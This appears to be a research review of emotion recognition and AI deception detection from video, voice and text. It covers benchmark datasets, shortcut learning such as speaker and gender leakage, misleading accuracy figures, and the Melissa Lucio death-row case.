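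*Authentic and Play-Acted Vocal Emotion Expressions Reveal Acoustic Differences* (Jürgens, Hammerschmidt and Fischer, 2011) compared recordings of people speaking emotionally on German radio with actors' performances of the same passages. The actors' pitch varied more, and their voice quality also differed. The measurements did not support the researchers' expectation that the actors would sound more aroused. A detector trained on actors could therefore learn features of acting that are absent from real anger or grief. The real recordings were also imperfect evidence, because the researchers had to infer the speakers' emotions from what they said and what had happened to them.

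### Can machine learning settle the dispute?

In a 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Barrett and colleagues examined machine-learning studies by supporters of both basic emotion theory and constructionism. According to InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, their main conclusion was that the models reproduced the assumptions and examples their makers had put into them, and so did not settle the dispute between the two theories.

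Researchers usually choose a list of emotions, collect examples, label each one and train a model to predict the labels. If the list contains six emotions, the model will sort every face into one of the six, even if the person is confused or in pain. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) reports that software in 2005 rated the Mona Lisa as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. These numbers measure how closely the painted face resembled the program's examples, not what Leonardo's sitter felt, which no one can check.

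High accuracy in classifying emotions would not prove that the emotion categories are natural. A model could also learn to separate photographs taken on Mondays from those taken on Tuesdays if the light differed. Researchers can instead remove the labels and see whether the examples form groups without them. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* (Azari, Westlin and colleagues, 2020), from Barrett's group, compared the two approaches using data on the brain, the body and subjective experience. Removing the labels still leaves some assumptions, since researchers decide which situations to include and what to measure.

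Cowen and Keltner's *Semantic Space Theory* (2021) had already partly answered this kind of criticism. It proposes using data to determine how many kinds of emotional response exist, whether people's categories describe them best, and whether they have sharp boundaries or blend into each other. This avoids forcing every face into one of six categories. But when the data consist of observers' labels, the method can only discover distinctions that observers make. The study of 45,231 reactions is less limited in this way because the participants described their own feelings.

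Barrett and colleagues recommend that researchers test different theories on the same varied data, including voice, words and context. This would be fairer than having each side train a model on examples chosen to suit its own view. The theories would still need to make different predictions about new people. If two theories predicted an angry employee's smile equally well, more data would not show whether the smile hid the anger or expressed it.

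### The Melissa Lucio case

In 2008, a Texas jury convicted Melissa Lucio of the capital murder of her two-year-old daughter, Mariah, and she received a death sentence. Prosecutors said Mariah had died from abuse and pointed to bruises all over her body. Lucio's lawyers say Mariah fell down a steep staircase two days before she died.

According to InternetUA, a Texas Ranger testified at Lucio's trial that her lowered head and averted gaze showed her guilt. Even perfect knowledge of her feelings would not have justified that conclusion, because a mother whose child has just died may look down out of grief, exhaustion, fear of the police or shame at not having prevented an accident. Treating any of these as evidence of murder is the Othello error. Liars and truth tellers also hardly differ in eye contact on average.

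Barrett and colleagues submitted an opinion that nobody can determine feelings or guilt from a face, and according to InternetUA, it helped stop Lucio's execution in 2022. It was one of several arguments, and ABC News' *Texas appeals court rejects ruling of innocence for woman on death row* (2026) describes an appeal that centred on the fall. Two days before the planned execution, the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals ordered a lower court to review some of Lucio's claims. In 2024 the original trial judge found Lucio "actually innocent" and found that prosecutors had presented false testimony and suppressed evidence.

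The appeals court voted five to four on September 24, 2026, to reject those findings. The majority wrote that the judge had relied too heavily on Lucio's version of events. *Texas court rejects death row inmate Melissa Lucio's bid for new trial* (Ardary, 2026) reports the court's view that Lucio had not shown that prosecutors withheld evidence that could have changed the verdict. Prosecutors had conceded during the appeal that they had withheld material evidence.

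No one can know how much the Ranger's testimony influenced the jury, which also heard about the bruises. But jurors could not test his claim that a lowered head meant guilt, and they had reason to regard him as an expert. Lucio, now 58, remains on death row, and her lawyers say they will appeal to the federal courts.

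## How do AI systems judge deceit from video and sound, and do their scores hold up?

Developers hope software can detect lies better than people can, because it can measure many weak cues at once and catch movements that people miss. *Can lies be faked?* (Camara, Maul and colleagues, 2022) lists several detectors with reported accuracies of 97% or more on videos of court testimony. When researchers test detectors on people and settings that were not in the training data, accuracy usually falls to between 50% and 60%.

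### One clip through a detector

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection*, built a typical detector from widely used parts. Given a 28-second clip of a witness, it would work as follows:

1. Software picks 64 frames spread evenly over the clip, then finds and aligns the face in each. An image-recognition network turns each face into a list of numbers, and another network tracks how the numbers change.
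2. A program called OpenFace estimates the strength of the facial action units and the direction of gaze. Another network estimates which emotion the face appears to show.
3. The sound becomes a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis, frequency on the other and brightness for loudness. An image network can process this like a photograph. Alternatively, a network already trained on speech extracts features from the raw recording.
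4. Fusion combines these streams. The detector either averages a separate score for each stream or passes all the features to a further network that weighs them together.
5. The detector outputs a score between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, any score of 0.5 or higher counts as a lie.

To train the detector, developers supply clips labelled as lies (Y = 1) or truths (Y = 0). An algorithm then adjusts the networks to reduce a measure of error called the loss:

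loss = −[Y log p + (1 − Y) log(1 − p)]

Here p is the detector's score. A score of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 if the clip is a lie and 1.61 if it is the truth. The formula doesn't specify which behaviour to look for, so the detector can use any difference between the lies and truths in its training clips, including lighting, camera angle or who is speaking.

Sampling frames also limits what a detector can catch. With 64 frames from a 28-second clip, the frames are more than 0.4 seconds apart, so a microexpression can easily fall between two of them. *DecepGPT* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses only eight frames per clip, or one every 3.5 seconds for a clip of that length, although it names microexpressions as a kind of evidence that investigators need.

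DecepGPT is one of several recent detectors that use a language model to write a short report before giving a verdict. The report lists visual and vocal cues and explains how they lead to the conclusion. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *DeceptionX* that investigators need this kind of chain of evidence because a label alone is not enough in a serious case. A written reason is easier to check than a number, since a reader can replay the clip to see, for example, whether the speaker looked away. But an accurate description doesn't show that looking away was a sign of lying, or that it determined the verdict.

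The way developers train these models is another reason for caution. Huang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o describe the video and write the reasoning for DecepGPT's training examples, and people then corrected the errors. Song, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkDeception*, rewarded their model for describing a conflict between words, face and voice when a clip was a lie, and penalised it for doing so when the clip was truthful. A separate reward for accurate descriptions discourages invented details, but training still encourages the model to describe a conflict whenever it is about to answer "lie", so that description isn't independent evidence for the verdict.

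### The videos and their labels

The table below describes six datasets that researchers have used to train and test detectors. The counts come from Huang and colleagues and from *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the report on a competition between detectors.

| Dataset | People | Clips | Lies / truths | Setting | What identifies a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-life Trial | 56 | 121 | 61 / 60 | Court cases | The outcome of the case |
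| Bag-of-Lies | 35 | 325 | 162 / 163 | Laboratory | Speakers chose whether to describe a picture truthfully |
| MU3D | 80 | 320 | 160 / 160 | Laboratory | Speakers gave two true and two false accounts of people they liked or disliked |
| Box of Lies | 26 | 1,049 | 862 / 187 | Game on a US talk show | Comparison with an object hidden from the other player |
| DOLOS | 213 | 1,675 | 899 / 776 | British comedy game show | The show revealed whether a story was true |
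| T4-Deception | 1,695 | 1,695 | 1,130 / 565 | Game show in four countries | The show revealed which of three contestants had the claimed profession |

Zhu and colleagues say that the labels for the trial clips are based on guilty verdicts, acquittals and exonerations. Mathur and Matarić (2021), in *Unsupervised Audio-Visual Subspace Alignment for High-Stakes Deception Detection*, also mention police testimony. A verdict is poor ground truth for half a minute of speech because a guilty defendant says many true things in court, an acquittal may mean only that the jury had doubts, and exonerations show that verdicts can be wrong. Jurors also watch the defendant, so if a nervous manner helped to convict some of these speakers, a detector trained on the verdicts would partly learn which behavior jurors distrust.

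The game shows have more reliable ground truth, and they supply 85% of the clips in the table. But the other players expect to be deceived, so the false statements resemble the poker bluff that Ekman excluded from his definition of lying. The performers also have little to fear if they fail to deceive anyone.

Camara and colleagues point out that the creators of Box of Lies labelled statements as lies when it was unclear whether they were true, which helps explain why 82% of the statements count as lies. When Camara and colleagues instead labelled each round of the game by whether the player described the object truthfully, 54% of rounds counted as lies.

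### High scores on familiar data

DecepGPT's accuracy depends on the dataset. When Huang and colleagues trained and tested it on clips from the same dataset, it scored 88% on trial clips, 73% on DOLOS, 63% on Bag-of-Lies and 61% on MU3D. On all four, it outperformed the older detectors they compared it with. Its scores on the two laboratory datasets, Bag-of-Lies and MU3D, are above the 54% average for human judges, although those judges watched different videos.

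Guo and colleagues found a similar gap with a detector that used only sound, which scored 76% on trial clips and 56% on each of the two laboratory datasets. The trial dataset is by far the smallest, and it contains patterns unrelated to lying that a detector can use, so the higher scores on trial clips may not be due to the high stakes in court.

People's results on the trial clips vary too. Camara and colleagues report that three annotators averaged 56% with the full clips and 47% with silent video. For *Deception Detection in Videos* (2017), Wu, Singh and colleagues had ten people judge each clip and scored it by the share who answered "lie". The viewers' combined votes reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.81, against 0.88 for the team's detector. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and guessing gives about 0.5.

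Combining ten opinions cancels some individual errors, which may explain why these viewers did so much better than the three annotators. Some of the viewers may also have recognised the speakers, because the dataset includes well-known trials. Wu and colleagues concluded that the clips were easier to judge than those in earlier research.

### Recognising people instead of lies

Wu and colleagues noticed that many speakers in the trial dataset appear in several clips and either always lie or always tell the truth. If researchers divide the clips at random, the same person can appear in both the training and test clips. The detector can then recognise the face or voice and repeat the label it learned for that person. One speaker accounts for 21 of the 110 trial clips that Camara and colleagues considered usable. If all 21 had the same label, a detector could get 19% of the clips right just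 by recognising this person.

Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by never using clips of the same person for both training and testing. Their AUC of 0.88 therefore can't come from recognising individuals. Huang and colleagues don't say whether they did the same with the trial clips, so some of DecepGPT's 88% could come from recognising speakers.

Separating the speakers doesn't remove a shortcut based on gender. Camara and colleagues found that 35% of the women's clips in the trial dataset were truthful, compared with 79% of the men's. In numbers, women told the truth in 24 of 68 clips and men in 33 of 42. Suppose a detector calls every woman a liar and every man truthful. It will be right about 44 women's clips and 33 men's clips:

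accuracy = (44 + 33) / 110 = 70%

This rule uses no information about anyone's behaviour, yet it slightly outperforms Camara and colleagues' own video network, which scored 69% on the same clips. A detector can usually infer gender from the face or voice without being given it. According to Camara and colleagues, Mambreyan and colleagues had already shown that a detector could exploit the imbalance. They list an accuracy of 57% for that team's movement-based detector and 65% for a version that included a gender classifier. A detector that learned this shortcut would wrongly accuse honest women more often than honest men.

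Small samples also make the scores uncertain. An accuracy of 88% on 121 clips has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way if every clip shows a different person. These clips show only 56 speakers, so the true margin is wider.

The choice of technical method can also change the result greatly. Wu and colleagues tried seven standard classifiers, the components that turn features into a verdict, on the same sound features, and the AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. If researchers try many combinations and emphasise the best, as is common, they are likely to overstate how well the system will work on new clips. Camara and colleagues list 18 published results on the trial dataset, which show a similar spread. The scores for video alone range from 57% to 100%, and Camara and colleagues say the study reporting 100% has a "vague methodology".

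### New people and new settings

A cross-domain test better predicts how a detector would perform in use, because the test clips have different speakers, cameras and kinds of lie from the training clips. When Guo and colleagues trained their sound-only detector on trial clips and tested it on laboratory clips, its accuracy fell from 76% to 47% on Bag-of-Lies and 52% on MU3D. Across all the dataset pairs they tested, detectors that used only visual or only vocal features averaged between 53% and 55%, and the best method of combining face and voice averaged 59%. Training on several datasets at once, with an algorithm designed to favour features that work in all of them, raised the best average to just under 60%.

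Scores varied widely from one dataset to another. One detector trained on both laboratory datasets scored 69% on trial clips but only 43% on Box of Lies. An investigator with a new kind of case couldn't know beforehand how well the detector would do.

DecepGPT did about as well as Guo and colleagues' best methods, though on a somewhat different set of tests. Huang and colleagues trained it on two of the three datasets DOLOS, Bag-of-Lies and MU3D, and tested it on the third. Its accuracy was 63% on DOLOS, 60% on Bag-of-Lies and 57% on MU3D, an average of 60%. Two older detectors averaged 53% and 54% in the same tests. When the training and test clips came from the same dataset, DecepGPT averaged 66% across the three datasets. Under the formula Φ(d/2), 60% accuracy corresponds to a d of about 0.5, close to that of the strongest single cue in the 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues.

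Camara and colleagues trained a network on trial clips, and it scored only 44% on Box of Lies. The network may have learned to judge by the speaker's gender. The gender imbalance in the trial clips is reversed in Box of Lies, where women's descriptions are truthful more often than men's. Labeling every woman as lying and every man as truthful would score 43% on Box of Lies, almost the same as the network.

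This suggests that the network relied on gender, but the reverse test doesn't fit that. A gender rule learned from Box of Lies would score 30% on the trial clips, but the network trained on the same data scored 59%. It must have learned something else, which could be a cue to lying or another shortcut common to both datasets. Adding game-show clips to the trial clips during training lowered accuracy on trial clips from 69% to 57%.

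### Could always giving the same answer do better?

If lies and truths are unequal in number, a detector can score above 50% by always giving the more common answer. The F1 score helps to expose this. For lies, it is:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

"Caught" is the number of lies the detector identifies, "false alarms" is the number of truths it labels as lies, and "missed" is the number of lies it labels as truths. F1 doesn't count the truths a detector correctly recognises, so a detector that labels everything as true has an F1 of 0, however accurate it is. Researchers often multiply the score by 100.

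Eighteen teams submitted results for the deception task of the SVC 2026 challenge. Zhu and colleagues report that the winner had an accuracy of 71% and an F1 score of 64. The next two teams had accuracies of 58% and 57% but F1 scores of only 8 and 11, which shows that a system's accuracy can be much higher than its F1 score.

The second team's two scores imply that the lies it caught made up about 2% of all the clips and the truths it recognised made up 56%. At least 56% of the clips were therefore truthful, so answering "truth" every time would have been almost as accurate. These figures assume that the organisers calculated F1 for lies, which their definitions leave in some doubt. If they calculated it for truths, the same reasoning applies with lies and truths swapped.

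The winner did much better than a system that always gives the same answer. By the same calculation, it detected at least 57% of the lies. It turns measurements of the face into sentences, such as one saying that a muscle movement is "clearly active", and a language model interprets them. However, Zhu and colleagues describe only the clips used in the first stage of the contest, 382 from DOLOS, and not those used in the final stage, which produced these scores, so it is hard to tell how different the final test was from the training data.

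The T4-Deception clips come from national versions of the game show *To Tell the Truth*, in which one honest contestant and two impostors claim the same profession. Two-thirds of the clips are therefore lies, so answering "lie" every time would score 67%. Huang and colleagues report that DecepGPT scored below this, averaging 62.6% when they trained and tested it on clips from the same country and 57.7% when they used different countries.

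The comparison with 67% is fair only if the test clips contained the same share of lies as the whole dataset. If the researchers had tested equal numbers of lies and truths, giving the same answer every time would have scored 50%. Huang and colleagues divided each country's clips into three parts and used each part in turn for testing, but they don't say how many lies each part contained.

In the tests between countries, DecepGPT scored 57.58%, 56.06% and 54.55% on Vietnamese clips after training separately on each of the other three countries. These scores match 38, 37 and 36 correct answers out of 66, the total number of Vietnamese clips. Since 44 of the 66 clips are lies, always answering "lie" would have scored 66.67%, higher than all three versions.

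The results within countries are less clear. The German accuracy of 61% and F1 of 53 can't both be correct if two-thirds of the test clips were lies and F1 measured success on lies. Either the test had a different mix of lies and truths, or the researchers calculated F1 another way. DecepGPT may well have done worse within countries too than if it had given the same answer for every clip, but we can't tell from the published figures.

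DecepGPT seems to have picked up a real difference between impostors and honest contestants, although always answering "lie" would have produced fewer mistakes. If the American test clips had the same share of lies as the full American dataset, DecepGPT's accuracy and F1 imply that it correctly labelled 73% of the lies and 49% of the truths. Random guesses with the same proportion of "lie" verdicts would have correctly labelled about 66% of the lies and 34% of the truths.

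DecepGPT does clearly better on DOLOS than a constant answer of "lie", which gives an accuracy of 54% and an F1 of 70. Huang and colleagues trained DecepGPT and an older detector, PECL, on the laboratory datasets and tested both on DOLOS. DecepGPT scored 63%, while PECL's scores were almost exactly those of the constant answer.

### The best evidence that detectors transfer

Mathur and Matarić trained a detector on 107 laboratory videos of people playing a game in which successful lies earned money, and tested it on 108 trial clips. They used the trial clips, without their labels, to transform the laboratory data so that its main patterns of variation lined up with those of the clips. The best of nine versions was right 74% of the time. Without this alignment, the versions scored between 42% and 62%.

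The researchers didn't use the trial labels in training, so the detector couldn't simply have learned which defendants were liars. But they could tell which version was best only by checking the results against those labels. The average across all nine versions was 64%, which is a better estimate of the accuracy to expect from a version chosen in advance. The best version used only visual cues, and adding sound reduced its accuracy to 64% or less. The method also needs a collection of videos from the new setting, which a police officer with one suspect wouldn't have.

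ThinkDeception has the strongest recent cross-domain results. Song and colleagues trained it on DOLOS and MDPE, another deception dataset, and report 71% accuracy on trial clips and 69% on Box of Lies. Three older detectors scored between 48% and 60% in the same tests. The trial clips are almost evenly divided between lies and truths, so giving the same answer every time would score only about 50%. The original training data for ThinkDeception's underlying language model may have included news about some of these trials. But that model scored only 40% on the clips before it was trained to detect deception, so memorized news coverage probably doesn't explain the result.

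The Box of Lies score is harder to interpret because Song and colleagues don't say how many of their test clips were lies. Always answering "lie" would score 82% on the original statements but only 54% on Camara and colleagues' rounds. ThinkDeception also analyses what people say, so neither score measures how much a face or tone of voice reveals. Song and colleagues also tested the system with parts of its training removed, but this gives only indirect evidence on that question. Without the reward for accurate descriptions of the face and voice, accuracy fell from 71% to 68% on the trial clips and didn't change on Box of Lies.

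### Can software catch job applicants who exaggerate?

*Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* compares software with professional interviewers. In the study, 121 applicants to a Taiwanese company recorded video answers to five questions about their past experience. They later completed a confidential questionnaire about their use of two honest tactics (promoting themselves and defending their record) and two deceptive ones (inventing or embellishing achievements, and leaving out damaging facts). A neural network learned to predict each applicant's score for each tactic, from 1 to 5, using only facial expressions and head movements.

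The study used real job applicants, which is an advantage over using actors or game-show players. The researchers reasonably argue that applicants know better than any observer whether they embellished. But an applicant who lies to an employer may also understate their lying in a questionnaire. Even if everyone answered the questionnaire honestly, each label describes a whole interview, so the network cannot identify which answer was false.

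The network may instead have learned what kind of person admits to embellishing. The researchers report that more neurotic and less extraverted applicants admitted to inventing more, which they take as evidence that the questionnaire is reliable. But they estimated personality with another AI model that analysed the applicants' facial expressions. If applicants who appear anxious also tend to score higher on the questionnaire, a network can predict those scores from their manner without detecting lies.

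In the study's most impressive result, the network explained between 79% and 92% of the variation in the four scores. To get enough examples, the researchers cut each video into 11 five-minute clips, each starting one minute after the previous one. They then randomly assigned 80% of the 1,331 clips to training and the rest to validation and testing. They don't mention keeping each person's clips in the same set. If they didn't, more than 90% of the test clips would share four minutes of video with a training clip. All 11 clips of a person also have the same scores, so the network could predict them well by recognising the applicant.

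A fairer test used videos of 30 other applicants. The correlation between the network's predictions and the applicants' questionnaire scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.72 across the four tactics, explaining about 28% to 52% of the variation. Three interviewers rated each applicant on the same questionnaire, and the correlation between their ratings and the applicants' scores ranged from −0.26 to 0.15. The network did considerably better than the interviewers on new people, but with only 30 applicants, a correlation of 0.53 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.75.

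The comparison also favoured the network because it had learned from 121 examples of how applicants complete this questionnaire, while the interviewers had only their general experience. Giving the interviewers the same examples would show how much of the difference came from this training. The researchers recommend using the network's predictions only to choose follow-up questions.

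## Can general-purpose multimodal models read deceit in conversation?

General-purpose multimodal models weren't trained on labelled lies, as the detectors in the previous section were, but anyone can show one a video and ask whether the speaker is lying. They could have an advantage over those detectors because they have learned from enormous amounts of text how people talk and what makes a story plausible, and don't depend on a few hundred clips.

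In a zero-shot test, the model gets only an instruction and the clip. A few-shot prompt adds some labelled examples, and fine-tuning trains the model further on many such examples.

### Does the model use the face or the words?

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, gave models the picture, the sound or the transcript of the same statements. The statements came from court clips in the Real-life Trial dataset and from MU3D clips, in which people describe someone they like or dislike. All the models in the table date from 2024, so they are about two years older than the leading models of late 2026, and the video and sound models were small even for their time. Only GPT-4o, from OpenAI, had labelled examples in its prompt.

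| Model | Input | Accuracy, trial clips | Accuracy, MU3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video | 52.1% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video and transcript | 64.5% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | Video | 51.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | Video and transcript | 63.6% | 52.5% |
| MERaLiON-AudioLLM | Sound | 66.9% | 49.1% |
| MERaLiON-AudioLLM | Sound and transcript | 66.1% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | Transcript | 79.6% | 55.7% |

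With only the picture, both video models performed close to chance. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's scores on MU3D show that it gave the same answer for all 320 clips. Adding the transcript raised both models' accuracy by 12 percentage points on the trial clips, so most of the information they could use was in the words. The sound model's 67% is weak evidence about tone of voice, because a recording also contains the words. Adding a transcript didn't help this model, as one would expect if it was already relying on the words.

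GPT-4o's 79.6% accuracy should also be treated with some caution. Its accuracy was 71.7% when the examples in the prompt were chosen at random, and rose when they were chosen to resemble the statement being judged. Some of the trials are well known, so its training data may include them. On MU3D, which has no famous cases or verdicts that the model could have drawn on, GPT-4o did about as well as people usually do.

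The models did poorly with video partly because they received only a small share of the frames. Qwen2-VL's developers trained it on two frames per second, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video's developers recommend 16 frames for a whole clip. LLaVA-NeXT-Video described one witness as a relaxed woman with "minimal hand gestures", whereas human annotators had recorded raised eyebrows, repeated nods and complex movements of both hands.

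Recognizing facial expressions and body movements more accurately might not have helped the models much, though. When Miah and colleagues gave GPT-4o human annotators' notes on each speaker's face and body in addition to the transcript, its accuracy on the trial clips rose from 71.7% to 72.9%, a difference of one or two clips out of 121. The same notes made two smaller models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, less accurate.

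Miah and colleagues are more hopeful about video because an older kind of network that they trained on the trial clips scored 82% from the picture alone, higher than any model scored from the transcripts. They suggest that it detected microexpressions and body movements, and that it scored only 54% on MU3D because the speakers there could mask these signs. A simpler explanation is that the network recognised the speakers in the trial clips, since Miah and colleagues don't mention keeping each speaker's clips together when they split the data into training and test sets. Recognising speakers wouldn't help in MU3D, where everyone both lies and tells the truth.

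Even after fine-tuning on MU3D, Qwen2-VL scored 52% from video and 56% with the transcript added, while Gemma 2 reached 67% from the transcript alone.

### A model that disbelieved almost everyone

*The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model Google released in 2024, several generations before its current Gemini 4. The model judged recordings with picture and sound, or with sound only. Its highest accuracy was 57.7%, on statements people made about their friends, and it judged 71.7% of those statements truthful. On recordings of people being questioned about cheating in a game, its bias reversed, and it judged more than three-quarters of them to be lying.

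*Can AI tell when someone’s lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one of the studies, the model identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. With equal numbers of lies and truths, that is an overall accuracy of 53%. The high rate for lies is not evidence of skill by itself, because a program that called everyone a liar would identify 100% of the lies.

How much such a bias lowers accuracy depends on how common lies are. If the two rates stayed the same, accuracy would fall from 53% when half the statements are lies to 26% when one in ten is.

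Markowitz and Levine's lowest result, 15.9%, came about in this way. It concerned interviews on which human judges are right more than 70% of the time. The researchers tested the model with an "ecological" base rate, meaning one closer to ordinary life, in which few people lie. Cohen, in *Can AI detect when a person is lying*, gives an accuracy of 42.7% for the longer interviews without that change. Suppose that half of the speakers lied in the first test and one in ten in the second. A model that caught 76% of the lies and recognised 9% of the truths would then produce both results:

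- half lies: 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.09 ≈ 43%
- one in ten lies: 0.1 × 0.76 + 0.9 × 0.09 ≈ 16%

The true rates may differ somewhat, but they must have been skewed in this direction. Someone who believed everyone would have been right 90% of the time in the second test.

It is less clear why the bias reversed. The setting may have influenced the model more than anything the speakers did, since its training data must contain many written accounts of interrogations, and the suspect in these often turns out to be guilty. Telling the model to judge as an FBI agent or as an undergraduate made no meaningful difference to its accuracy.

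Other models have the opposite bias, toward judging statements true. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, a later study by the same two researchers, cites a 2024 experiment in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard judged nearly everything they read to be true, even with a prompt meant to make them suspicious. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) reports a similar pattern in three 2025 models, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's R1, which were accurate on truths and poor on lies. Two of these, o4-mini and R1, reason step by step before they answer, but this did not remove the bias.

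### Does it help to give the model a theory?

A model might detect lies better if given research on lying. Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested this in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* by building a searchable library for each of seven theories, including Ekman's account of leakage and Levine's own truth-default theory. Where possible, the theorists chose the works to include. For each statement, software found the six most relevant passages and added them to the prompt.

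Four models judged 700 reviews and transcripts in this way. GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 date from 2024. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash date from 2026 and are the closest to current models in any of these tests, though Anthropic has since released Sonnet 5.5 and even stronger models.

The models were right 54.5% of the time with the passages and 54.6% without them. The instructions summarised the theory's main principles in both cases, so the comparison shows only that adding the passages didn't help. Both scores are below the 59% that answering "truthful" every time would have achieved, since 416 of the 700 statements were truthful.

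What the theories did change was how suspicious the models were. The verifiability approach holds that honest people offer details that others could check, and models that followed it believed only 32% of statements. With truth-default theory, they believed 88%. The effect is easiest to see in one set of 112 interviews about cheating, in which 94 people were honest. These are the results without the extra passages:

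| Theory in the instructions | Truths recognised | Lies recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability approach | 24.2% | 75.0% | 32.4% |
| Truth-default theory | 84.6% | 16.7% | 73.7% |

Neither version could distinguish the liars from the honest people, since the first two columns average about 50% in both rows. Truth-default theory scores 41 points higher in the last column only because the two versions have different biases and most people in that group were honest.

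Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate on average than the other three models, and more likely to judge statements true. Since most of the statements were true, this tendency alone would have raised its score. The study used only text, which put theories about faces and voices at a disadvantage, as Markowitz and Levine acknowledge.

### Twelve models and a game of Werewolf

People usually lie to someone who can answer, in front of others who know different things, rather than in isolated clips. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called MIDA, built from video recordings of the party game *One Night Ultimate Werewolf*. Each player has a secret role, some act in secret during a "night" phase, and everyone then argues about who the werewolves are. As on the game shows, the players expect to be deceived, but the researchers can work out what each player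 knew.

MIDA contains 2,360 utterances, 819 from games between novices and 1,541 from YouTube videos of more experienced players. Each has one of three labels:

- **True:** the statement agrees with what the speaker knew at that moment.
- **False:** the statement contradicts what the speaker knew.
- **Neutral:** the speaker's knowledge doesn't settle it, as with questions, guesses and opinions.

In an earlier version of the paper, Kang and colleagues illustrate the labels with a villager claiming to be a villager (true), a werewolf claiming to be the Seer (false) and a player saying "I think Paul is suspicious" (neutral). Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the labels using the transcripts, the rules and a handwritten record of the night's events. People then checked a fifth of the novice games and agreed with 96.6% of the labels in them.

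Most utterances in the game are neutral, so overall accuracy means little. In the novice games, answering "neutral" every time would score 84.5%, more than any of the 12 models. Kang and colleagues therefore also report "binary accuracy", which counts only the utterances that are true or false, about 127 in the novice games. The name is misleading, because the models could still answer "neutral", which always counted as wrong. Guessing at random among the three labels therefore scores 33% instead of 50%, and a model that usually answers "neutral" can score close to zero.

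The table gives the results for six of the models in the novice games. The last column is the F1 score for lies, out of 100.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Binary accuracy | F1 for lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 27.6% | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.3% | 39.4% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.7% | 10.2% | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 26.0% | 19.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 71.7% | 4.7% | 5.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.2% | 68.5% | 0.0 |

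Llama 3 8B had the highest binary accuracy of all 12 models but identified no lies. It scored well because it called a great many statements true, and most of the novices' factual claims were true. GPT-4o was the best at finding lies, but it was still poor at it. The other six models were GPT-5 nano and five small open models: InternVL3.5, Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3 and a small version of DeepSeek R1. All 12 came out in 2024 or 2025, so even the newest was more than a year old by late 2026, and several were budget versions.

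Kang and colleagues attribute the many neutral answers partly to safety training that makes models avoid firm judgements. That may be so, and the answer options may also have contributed. "Neutral" meant that the statement was uncheckable, but with no option for "I can't tell", it was also the only answer available when a model was uncertain.

The scores in the table can't show whether the models read faces. For GPT-4o mini, the scores are identical to the results Kang and colleagues elsewhere label as text only. To find out what the other signals added, the researchers had the model describe the speaker's face, body or voice and then reason from that description. For the voice, the model worked from acoustic measurements made by other software.

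Each of these steps made GPT-4o mini worse at telling true from false. Its binary accuracy fell from 39.4% to 32.3% with the face, 37.8% with the body and 36.2% with the voice. When the model received all the signals together, its accuracy fell to 15.0%, which is about 19 correct answers instead of 50. Overall accuracy rose by up to eight points when the model described one signal at a time, but a model can raise it here just by answering "neutral" more often. Qwen2.5-VL's binary accuracy also fell with all three kinds of description.

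The conversation mattered much more. Without the earlier dialogue, GPT-4o mini's binary accuracy fell to 13.4%. Adding a running record of what each player had claimed, seen and done raised accuracy slightly above its original level, to 41.7%. A player's claim to be the Seer is hard to judge from their face, but easier to doubt if someone else has already made the same claim.

Kang and colleagues describe the ability to "read the room" as a core part of human intelligence that these models lack. However, they didn't test people on the same task, and the human annotators could see the secret roles when they checked the labels. Human viewers might also do badly, since experienced players do deceive each other in this game. The results therefore show that the models were unreliable, but not that they were worse than people.

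### When two clips look the same

Bian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What People Choose Not to Say*, object that a choice between "lie" and "truth" hides most of what people do with information. Their benchmark, InfoCon, has 29,480 clips of up to 12 seconds and distinguishes six strategies. A speaker may:

- disclose everything relevant;
- withhold part of it while saying nothing false;
- let something slip by accident;
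- make something up;
- avoid answering;
- deny or reverse an accusation.

Bian and colleagues group the first three as consistent with truthful communication and the others as inconsistent with it. This grouping differs from the usual distinction between truth and lies. Ekman would count deliberate withholding as a lie, while someone who changes the subject may have said nothing false.

The models see only the clip, but an AI annotation system chose the labels using the whole film or game and a separate source, such as the screenplay. In one clip from the 1935 film *Becky Sharp*, Becky tells Rawdon that she has something to sell that will interest him. The plot makes clear that she is deliberately withholding what it is, but nothing in the 11-second clip shows this. An actress could deliver the line the same way in a story where Becky had nothing to hide.

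Bian and colleagues accept that similar clips can therefore have different labels, and that a well-supported label may not be recoverable from the clip. If nothing in the picture or sound distinguishes 100 clips, of which 60 are honest and 40 deceptive, the best strategy for any model, however capable, is to call them all honest, which gives an accuracy of 60%.

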